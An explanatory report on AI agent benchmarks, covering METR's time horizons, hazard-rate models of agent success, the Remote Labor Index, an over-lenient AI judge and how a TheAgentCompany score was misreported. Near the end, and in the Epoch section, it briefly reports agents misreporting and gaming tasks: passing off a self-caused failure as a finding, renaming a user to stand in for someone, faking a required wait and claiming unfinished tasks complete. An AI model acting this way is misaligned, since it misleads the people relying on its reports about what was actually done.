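METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published by METR on 20 November 2026). METR added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

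Longer tasks help fill in the missing upper end of the curve, but timing several engineers on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so METR has to rely on fewer timings or on estimates. The task lengths on the horizontal axis are therefore less certain in the range needed to measure the newest models.

METR also tested work that depends on judgement, since the update is about how far AI can take over AI research. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

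One likely cause of this gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore not apply to tasks that are hard to check. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on those tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

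### A half-life for agents

METR's logistic curve fits the data, but it doesn't explain why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short stretch, for something that hasn't failed yet. If an agent has the same hazard rate for every minute of human working time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

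success = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

where T is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T is the agent's half-life.

On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice, which puzzles many people about METR's chart. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, its chance of getting both days right is 25%.

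The model uses the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. It fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

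The constant-hazard model fit people less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model predicts that they would succeed only about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes.

Ord also gave a less flattering explanation. The data mixes people of different ability, so the group's hazard can appear to fall even when no individual's does. Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect on a single agent's results. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, with almost all of the ten-hour successes coming from the easier half. If the hazard were constant, a 72% success rate at one hour would imply less than 4% at ten hours.

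### A hazard that falls

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is the usual next step up from constant hazard, with one extra number, k:

success = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

The hazard stays constant during a task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord was convinced because k came out below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin in each case. The better fit alone would not have been enough, because an extra parameter always improves the fit. The values of k cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years. Newer models have longer horizons because their hazard is lower at every point in the task, while the shape of the curve stays about the same.

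The correction is good news for tasks longer than the 50% horizon and bad news for shorter ones. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. The horizons at other success rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 13 hours | 6 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
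| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 8 hours | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes | 16% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 10 hours | 4.4 hours | 24 minutes | 20% |

All four curves describe an agent that succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks. Their 80% horizons differ by a factor of two, and their 99% horizons by a factor of about 17. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, though the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

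Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take hundreds of attempts on short tasks, scored by a grader that is almost never wrong. Until someone does that, a 99% horizon depends mostly on the choice of curve, and the extrapolation can go badly wrong. Hamilton's k for people is about 0.37, which implies that a group of people with a 40-hour half-life would have an implausible 99% horizon of less than two seconds.

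The shape also affects how long users would wait for reliable agents. Before the 99% horizon is as long as the 50% horizon is now, the 50% horizon has to double about six times with a constant hazard and about ten times with k = 0.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, the wait is about two years in the first case and nearly three and a half in the second.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how uncertain the shape is for a single model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record in December 2025, and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, and k = 0.6 would imply about 44 minutes. Ord expected Hamilton's analysis to give this model a lower k, closer to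 the human value, but the estimate was close to those of the other models. Ord says he is puzzled by this and suspects noise.

Outside METR's tasks, success can fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the hazard were constant, the success rate on the longer tasks would be about 21%. Researchers at MIT also found that success falls only slightly with length.

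The hazard falls with task length in METR's data, while Sinha and colleagues saw errors become more frequent as a run went on. Both can be true because they measure different things. Sinha and colleagues followed models through a single run of identical steps, whereas METR compares short tasks with longer ones and doesn't record when in an attempt the fatal mistake happened. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the falling hazard by itself, and so could mistakes at the start of an attempt. For example, if an agent usually goes wrong by misreading the instructions, a task with twice as many claims to enter is not much riskier.

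### The case against the chart

Witkin argues that METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR listed the main differences from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes are rarely punished, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. The expense claim task in OSWorld 2.0 is harder than most of METR's tasks in that last respect, because a new email arrives halfway through.

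METR also scored the tasks of a minute or longer for messiness, based on 16 such features. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It is a fair warning about what agents could do in early 2025, but the chart's main claim is about how fast agents are improving, and a low success rate at one point in time doesn't measure that. Messy tasks may also be longer, which would explain part of the shortfall.

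METR's best response to doubts about whether its tasks are realistic is the November update, which added open-ended tasks and judgement tasks. The weak results on the judgement tasks partly support Witkin. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also partly supports Witkin, because it finds far shorter time horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

Another common objection is that the 50% threshold is too low. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of claims about AI progress, argue that an agent that fails half the time is not much use. METR agrees that many jobs need a much higher success rate. It chose 50% because that point is the easiest to estimate reliably, and it also publishes 80% horizons. In the original study, the 80% horizons were a quarter as long as the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 days compared with every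 212. This pattern held for the years up to 2025 as a whole, but not for every new model. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but hardly improved at 80%, so a customer who needed reliable work would have gained little from the upgrade.

Witkin's most serious objection is about the human timings. The times for the 97 HCAST tasks come from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, so they may not be typical. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded them for taking longer.

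The pay scheme also rewarded speed. Engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for completing a task successfully and another for being the fastest. The first bonus was half their hourly rate multiplied by the average number of hours the task took, and the second was their full rate multiplied by the same average. On a task that took four hours on average, working an extra hour earned one more hour's pay, while being the fastest earned four more, so an engineer with a good chance of being the fastest had more reason to work quickly than slowly.

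ErnestScribbler tested how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. The reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong nine days after METR's update, no longer treats each task's human time as exactly known:

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| allow for uncertainty in each time | confidence intervals 14% wider |
| take failed human attempts into account | horizons 28% to 47% longer |
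| assume all times are off by as much as people typically differ | horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. With a four-month doubling time, an error by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which agents reach any given horizon by about five months. So Witkin is right that nobody should take "12 hours" literally, but the small number of timings is not a strong reason to doubt the trend.

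An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical engineer would need. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR reports.

Memorised answers could bias the trend in the opposite direction, as they could on SWE-bench Pro. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used for the chart. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't address this, because it changes only the human times, not the models' successes.

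## How do agents score on work that people are paid for?

Testing agents on jobs that clients have already paid someone to do is one answer to the complaint that METR's tasks are too artificial. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on Upwork. In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them, and by July 2026 the figure was about 16%. The best scores on six other tests of professional work from the same period range from 3% to 65%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

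### The Remote Labor Index

Each project consists of a brief, any accompanying files and the work the professional delivered. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only file is a voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and about $630, because some projects are very large.

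The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare each deliverable with the professional's work, taking 11 minutes on average, and judge whether it meets the brief equally well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the share of accepted projects is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues considered using rubrics, but found in early trials that work such as a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

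The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful grading because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every deliverable that the graders had passed, which is a better safeguard.

The automation rate covers only the kinds of freelance work in the index, so it is not the share of all freelance work that AI could take over. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, being part of a team or waiting for results. It also leaves out some work that agents may be good at, such as back-end programming, because it is hard to check on the graders' web platform.

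The human score is 100% by definition, since the professional's own work sets the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably fall short on some projects, just as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted.

### From 6 projects to 38

| Agent | Accepted projects | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
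| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 240 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 240 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026, first figure) | 35 of 218 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (current figure) | 38 of 240 | 15.8% |

The counts are calculated from the published rates. Mazeika and colleagues write that they score agents on the 230 projects they keep private, but the rates give whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.

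Fable 5 has two figures, 16.1% and 15.8%, because the first covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* gave the 16.1% figure and also reported that the restrictions had ended. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now shows 15.8%, which is consistent with three successes among the remaining 22. Fable 5 is the newest model on that leaderboard, which has no scores yet for GPT-6 Astra or the later versions of Fable.

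With 240 projects, the 15.8% score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so Fable 5 might well score from 11% to 20% on other projects of the same kind. That range is still clearly above the scores of a year ago.

The agents' working conditions also improved between the two dates, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
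|---|---|---|
| Harness | OpenHands or a computer-use harness from Scale AI | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added control of the desktop |
| Tools | generators for images, speech and video | a desktop with over 30 professional programs |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit per project | not given | 24 hours |
| Review before delivery | not given | a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it |

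Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the review loop has a separate agent open the files, compare them with the brief and send back the problems it finds until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results but did not say by how much. No older model has a score with the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 6 projects to 38 came from better models.

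Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare, because both ran in Claude Code with the same review loop. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, and the testers set the limits high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. Most of the rise from 20 projects to 38 therefore probably came from the model.

The first agents' work fell far short of professional standards. In about 400 evaluations at launch, graders found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and contradictions between files in 14.8%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly at sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and web charts. The projects they completed were also cheap. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so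 it completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value.

Fable 5's failures look much more like finished work. Its ring is far better than earlier models' attempts, though the metal claws holding the stone are crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would still reject the ring, as well as the model's tree-care advertisement and floor plan.

### An AI judge that was too generous

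The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge. The judge inspected both deliverables in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The testers adjusted its threshold until its overall pass rate on four older agents matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used it unchanged on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
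|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the agents almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its rates for the new models were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. Anyone relying on those rates would have believed that agents could do nearly a fifth of the projects months before Fable 5 reached 16%.

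The judge became less accurate as the agents improved. It passed at most about 3% of the older agents' work that people had rejected. On GPT-5.5, it passed 43 projects and people passed 15, so it passed at least 28 of the 225 projects that people had rejected, or 12%. Setting the threshold on older models didn't prevent these errors, because the newer models' failed work looked better.

For example, GPT-5.5's bathroom design included an attractive picture of the room, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the file in a 3D program to notice. Operating such programs is one of the things agents are worst at, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

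### Six other tests

Like the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GDPval compares an agent's work with a professional's, but agents have scored much higher on it. Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of GDPval's tasks in September 2025. A month later, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model from the same company, scored 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that GDPval's tasks were mostly clear one-off assignments that gave the model everything it needed. A newer internal version, GDPval v2, uses longer projects. OpenAI has published gains on it, such as 6.2 points for GPT-6.2 Astra over its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

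Several newer tests make agents search for the information they need. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out projects for five to ten days, sending emails and building spreadsheets as they would for a client. This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that require those files. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from the annual accounts. Each task has a rubric of about four criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them.

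Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 24.0%, but it was not significantly better than GPT-5.2's 23.0%. The way the experts built the tasks may have affected the ranking. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response, which probably made the tasks harder especially for those three models, and neither leader was among them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the AI judge. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of criteria and showed no sign of favouring its own answers, though the check covered only 84 criteria from its own work.

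*AA-Briefcase*, from the company Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks based on projects of several weeks, with thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best result in June 2026 but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

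GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading and law. In the finance task, the model has to find facts about a company takeover in some 2,000 files, according to the business site Under30CEO. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. Each field has equal weight, so a model that scored 12% overall with zeros in both would average about 15% in the other nine.

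*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, concentrates on professional software. Its tasks come from projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. They cover 55 fields, such as architecture and game design, and most require the agent to use both a command line and ordinary desktop programs. VentureBeat's *Surprise upset* reports that over 90% of the grading is automated and that GPT-5.5 led in June with a score of 24.0%. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* still put success at about one task in four. Results varied widely with difficulty, with the best system scoring below 50% on the benchmark's easiest level and below 10% on its hardest.

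Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in October, averaging 65% of the rubric.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Length | What the score counts | Best system | Score |
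|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | experts from 44 occupations | shorter than the Remote Labor Index | work that graders rate at least as good as a professional's | Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | past freelance projects | median 11.5 hours | work that a client would accept | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | simulated banking, consulting and law projects | about 1.4 hours | tasks with every criterion met | Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 | 24.0% |
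| Agents' Last Exam | experts' past projects | days or weeks | tasks passed in full | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | 24.0% |
| AA-Briefcase | office projects with thousands of files | projects of several weeks | tasks with every criterion met | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3% |
| GDPx | 14 specialist companies | agent may take 8 hours | average over three attempts | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 12% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's regular work | not given | average share of the rubric met | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 65% |

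The lengths measure different things. The 1.4 hours for APEX-Agents is the average time experts took on a sample of 96 tasks, while the eight hours for GDPx is the agent's time limit.

### The effect of the scoring rule

The gap between 65% and 3% mostly disappears when both tests are scored as all or nothing. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task behind the 65% if an employee had handed it in. That score therefore becomes 0%, lower than the 3% on AA-Briefcase.

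In one research pilot, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report can meet many criteria for layout, coding and analysis and still have a false conclusion.

The tasks that remain in Epoch's test are the ones that AI fails. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six models tested in a later round in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees.

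APEX-Agents gives the best measurement of how much the scoring rule matters, because Vidgen and colleagues scored the same attempts in several ways. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted each task eight times:

| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| every criterion met in all eight attempts | 13.4% |
| every criterion met, average of single attempts | 24.0% |
| every criterion met in at least one of eight attempts | 36.7% |
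| average share of criteria met | 39.5% |

The highest score is almost three times the lowest. Partial credit made an even bigger difference for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0. Each task there has about 27 checkpoints instead of four criteria, so there are more ways to narrowly miss a perfect result.

Figures for *Agents' Last Exam* are easy to confuse for the same reason. GPT-5.5's 24.0% is the share of tasks it fully passed. The 53.6 that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol probably includes partial credit, as did OpenAI's November comparison of newer models on this benchmark, so the two figures probably can't be compared directly. OpenAI's comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 40.5, although its share of fully passed tasks in June was below GPT-5.5's 24.0%.

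### Searching for the facts

Agents probably score lower on the newer office tests than on GDPval partly because the newer tests require them to find information. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which developed APEX-Agents, attributes the low scores on that test to scattered and ambiguous information, according to Geo News (2026). SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for giving the model every detail it needs in the prompt, when collecting those details is a large part of most jobs.

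The test results only partly fit this explanation. Scores are 24% with 166 files per workplace, 3% with thousands, and zero for nearly every model in the takeover with 2,000 files. But most models do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on APEX-Agents, even though it requires little searching because the brief and attached files contain what the agent needs. Models also scored close to zero on GDPx's law tasks, so the 2,000 finance files may not be the only reason for the zeros in the takeover.

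None of these tests measures the effect, which would require giving agents the same tasks twice, once with the necessary facts in the prompt and once with the facts spread over many files. The closest is the experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, in which clearer instructions made agents more reliable on desktop tasks. But those instructions removed doubt about what the user wanted, which is only one part of gathering context.

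### Length

Project length is a less convincing explanation, even though METR found that success falls with length on coding tasks. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the professional, success did not fall with length and, if anything, rose slightly. Agents still fail at some jobs that are quick for people, such as writing down music from a recording or trying out a fast-moving game, but they finish some digital art and programming in minutes that takes a person hours. Each model had only 15 to 38 successes to divide among the length groups, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect of length.

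APEX-Agents shows no clear effect of task length either. Experts estimated that its law tasks take 2.4 hours on average and its banking tasks 1.4 hours, yet Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.9% on law and 26.7% on banking. It scored lowest on consulting, at 19.3%, where tasks take an estimated 1.7 hours. The top score on *Agents' Last Exam*, whose projects took experts days or weeks, is the same as the top score on APEX-Agents, although a newer model achieved it.

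Length may still matter within one kind of work. It just doesn't predict which of these tests will have the lower score.

### Files and software

Most tasks in APEX-Agents only require a written answer. The three best models scored 5 to 7 points lower on the 58 tasks that ask for a new or edited document, spreadsheet or presentation. These tasks may also be harder in other ways, so handling files may not account for the whole difference. Even if it did, the difference is much too small to explain why agents do so badly on the Remote Labor Index.

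There, however, the agent has to produce different kinds of files, including videos, building plans and 3D models, and then look at or listen to them to notice mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of software. GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but below 50% on the easiest level of their benchmark, which adds desktop programs.

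### The same model on different tests

Since the best scores come from different months, part of the spread could be due to better models. Comparing one model across tests removes that factor. The following scores all count only complete or acceptable work, so partial credit plays no role either:

| Model | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
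| GPT-5 | 18.3% | – | 1.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | – | 2.1% to 2.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | – | 3.75% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 24.0% | 6.25% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | below 24.0% | 15.8% | 3% |

The first three models scored five to eleven times as high on APEX-Agents as on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index requires less searching, which should have made it easier, and task length seems to matter little. The most likely causes of the gap are therefore its visual and technical files and its stricter standard. The APEX-Agents criteria cover only what is essential to the task, while a client who commissions a logo also cares whether it looks good. To separate the effect of the files from that of the standard, people would have to judge the APEX-Agents answers as a client would.

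Fable 5, however, did acceptable work on 15.8% of the freelance projects, which have the more difficult files, but met every criterion on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks. A plausible reason is that the AA-Briefcase tasks require searching through thousands of messages. Another is that their rubrics are long, and the chance of a perfect score drops quickly as criteria are added, as it did for the ledger with 20 criteria.

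Some older scores look low today because they come from older models. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in about eight months, so the 24.0% on APEX-Agents from January is a poor guide to current models. Newer results are not always comparable, though. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public APEX-Agents leaderboard now uses maximum reasoning effort and the latest version of the tools. For AA-Briefcase, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives ratings of 1,562 for Astra and 1,662 for Fable 5.1. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how many tasks they finished.

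The best score on GDPx is only 12%, even though Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, is newer than any model in the table, so the low scores can't be explained by the models' age. One reason for them is that safety filters blocked some models' work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Harder tasks, stricter grading or the need to search large collections of files could explain the rest, but the published scores don't separate these effects.

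The ranking of models also changes between tests. GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 on *Agents' Last Exam*, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, so the tests differ in more than difficulty. Fable 5 may be stronger at design, and its larger budget for the freelance projects may have helped. Nobody has published Fable 5's score with the $50 limit that GPT-5.5 had.

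## Is a moderate success rate progress or shortfall?

In May 2025, the best AI agent completed 30.3% of the tasks in a benchmark that simulates work at a software company. News sites reported that AI agents fail 70% of office tasks, while one of the benchmark's creators was confident that agents would eventually complete more than 90%. People who argue about such a score often have different concerns, such as whether the agent is usable now, how fast agents are improving, or whether the test was designed to make agents fail.

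### A simulated software company

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, describe the benchmark TheAgentCompany in *The Agent Company*. It simulates a firm with internal websites for code, shared files, project planning and chat. The agent can message its colleagues, all played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 175 tasks, 69 are software engineering, 29 human resources and 28 project management, and most of the rest are administration, data science and finance. In one finance task, the agent must fill in part of a US tax form from the company's records and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

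Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and the agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. The benchmark also reports a score with partial credit:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

In one example, an agent moves unfinished work to the next planning period and notifies the people responsible, but fails to run a script and never writes its report. It earns 4 of 8 points and receives a score of 25%.

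Because the formula holds back half the credit until a task is complete, the published scores understate how many points the agents earned. The last column reverses the formula:

| Model | Tasks completed | Score with partial credit | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 45% |
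| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 25% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result when the benchmark came out in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best in the May 2025 version. Gemini earned only about a quarter of the points, on average, on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

### How 30% became 70%

*The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At*, an article by Wilkins on the news site Futurism, converted the 30.3% success rate into a failure rate of about 70%. It also gave a failure rate of 61.7% with partial credit, but the correct subtraction gives 60.7%. Even 60.7% is not a failure rate, because the scoring formula withholds half the credit earned on unfinished tasks. Gemini missed about 52% of the points.

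Wilkins paired the result with a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner (2025) that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls. The forecast is about projects, many of which Gartner considered misguided experiments, so it is not a second measurement of how often agents fail.

The claim lost more detail as it spread. Relaying an article in The Register, Mezha's *AI agents fail 70% of office tasks* credited the study to Carnegie Mellon and the software company Salesforce, although the paper lists no Salesforce author. Mezha also gave a success rate of 30 to 35%, and the upper figure probably comes from a separate Salesforce study. *Researchers Give Artificial Intelligence Failing Grade in use by Employees* (Swaney, 2025) repeated the Salesforce credit in October. In January, TechCentral.ie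 (2026) still presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result as the state of current AI, although newer models had beaten it on the same benchmark months earlier.

"Office tasks" is also a loose description of a test in which about 40% of the tasks are software engineering. No one knows how many tasks an ordinary employee would fail, because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to measure a human baseline. Some failures came from the harness. For example, a welcome message covered the file-sharing site, and the agent could not find the button to close it because the harness gave it web pages as text. An agent that could see the page had less trouble.

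Xu and colleagues concluded that agents could do a good share of the simpler tasks alone, but that long and difficult tasks were still out of reach. They warned readers not to infer from the benchmark whether any job was at risk, because it doesn't cover all the tasks of any occupation. They also thought their tasks were easier than much real work, since a program had to be able to check most of the results.

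Two of the authors spoke to PYMNTS about the original 24%. Boxuan Li said agents could make workers more productive but were too risky for critical business tasks. Yufan Song agreed that agents could not yet replace people, but was confident that models would one day complete more than 90% of the benchmark.

Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model on TheAgentCompany, so the best guide to newer agents is other tests of digital work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in business software, and counts a task as a success only if the agent meets every requirement for the result, the steps taken and company policy. *EverydayBench* (2026) covers everyday digital work, such as comparing options or making a plan. *DeliverBench* (2026) splits 11 professional projects into 150 subtasks, and *CLASHarness* (2026) tests computer use when several agents come into conflict.

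| Benchmark | Best system | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| *CLASHarness*, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 25% of tasks |
| *DeliverBench*, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 50% of subtasks |
| *EverydayBench*, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.5% of tasks |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, October 2026 | best of 16 systems | 83.6% of tasks |

None of these numbers can be compared with the 30.3% to measure progress, because the tasks and the rules for passing differ. Someone could quote a recent score to argue either that agents fail most tasks or that they complete most of them.

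### The level reading

If we judge a success rate by its level rather than by how much it has improved, 30% means the agent isn't fit for the job. A company would not keep a bookkeeper who gets seven ledgers in ten wrong just because the previous one got eight wrong. The company would have to pay for the mistakes and for someone to find them.

An agent's failures can be hard to find. When one agent in TheAgentCompany couldn't find the person it needed to ask, it gave another user that person's name. Another agent was told to wait ten minutes for a colleague's reply before contacting the chief executive, but only simulated the wait. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a more recent benchmark, agents often declared a task complete without having attempted some of the required steps. If someone has to check every result closely enough to catch such failures, the agent may save little time.

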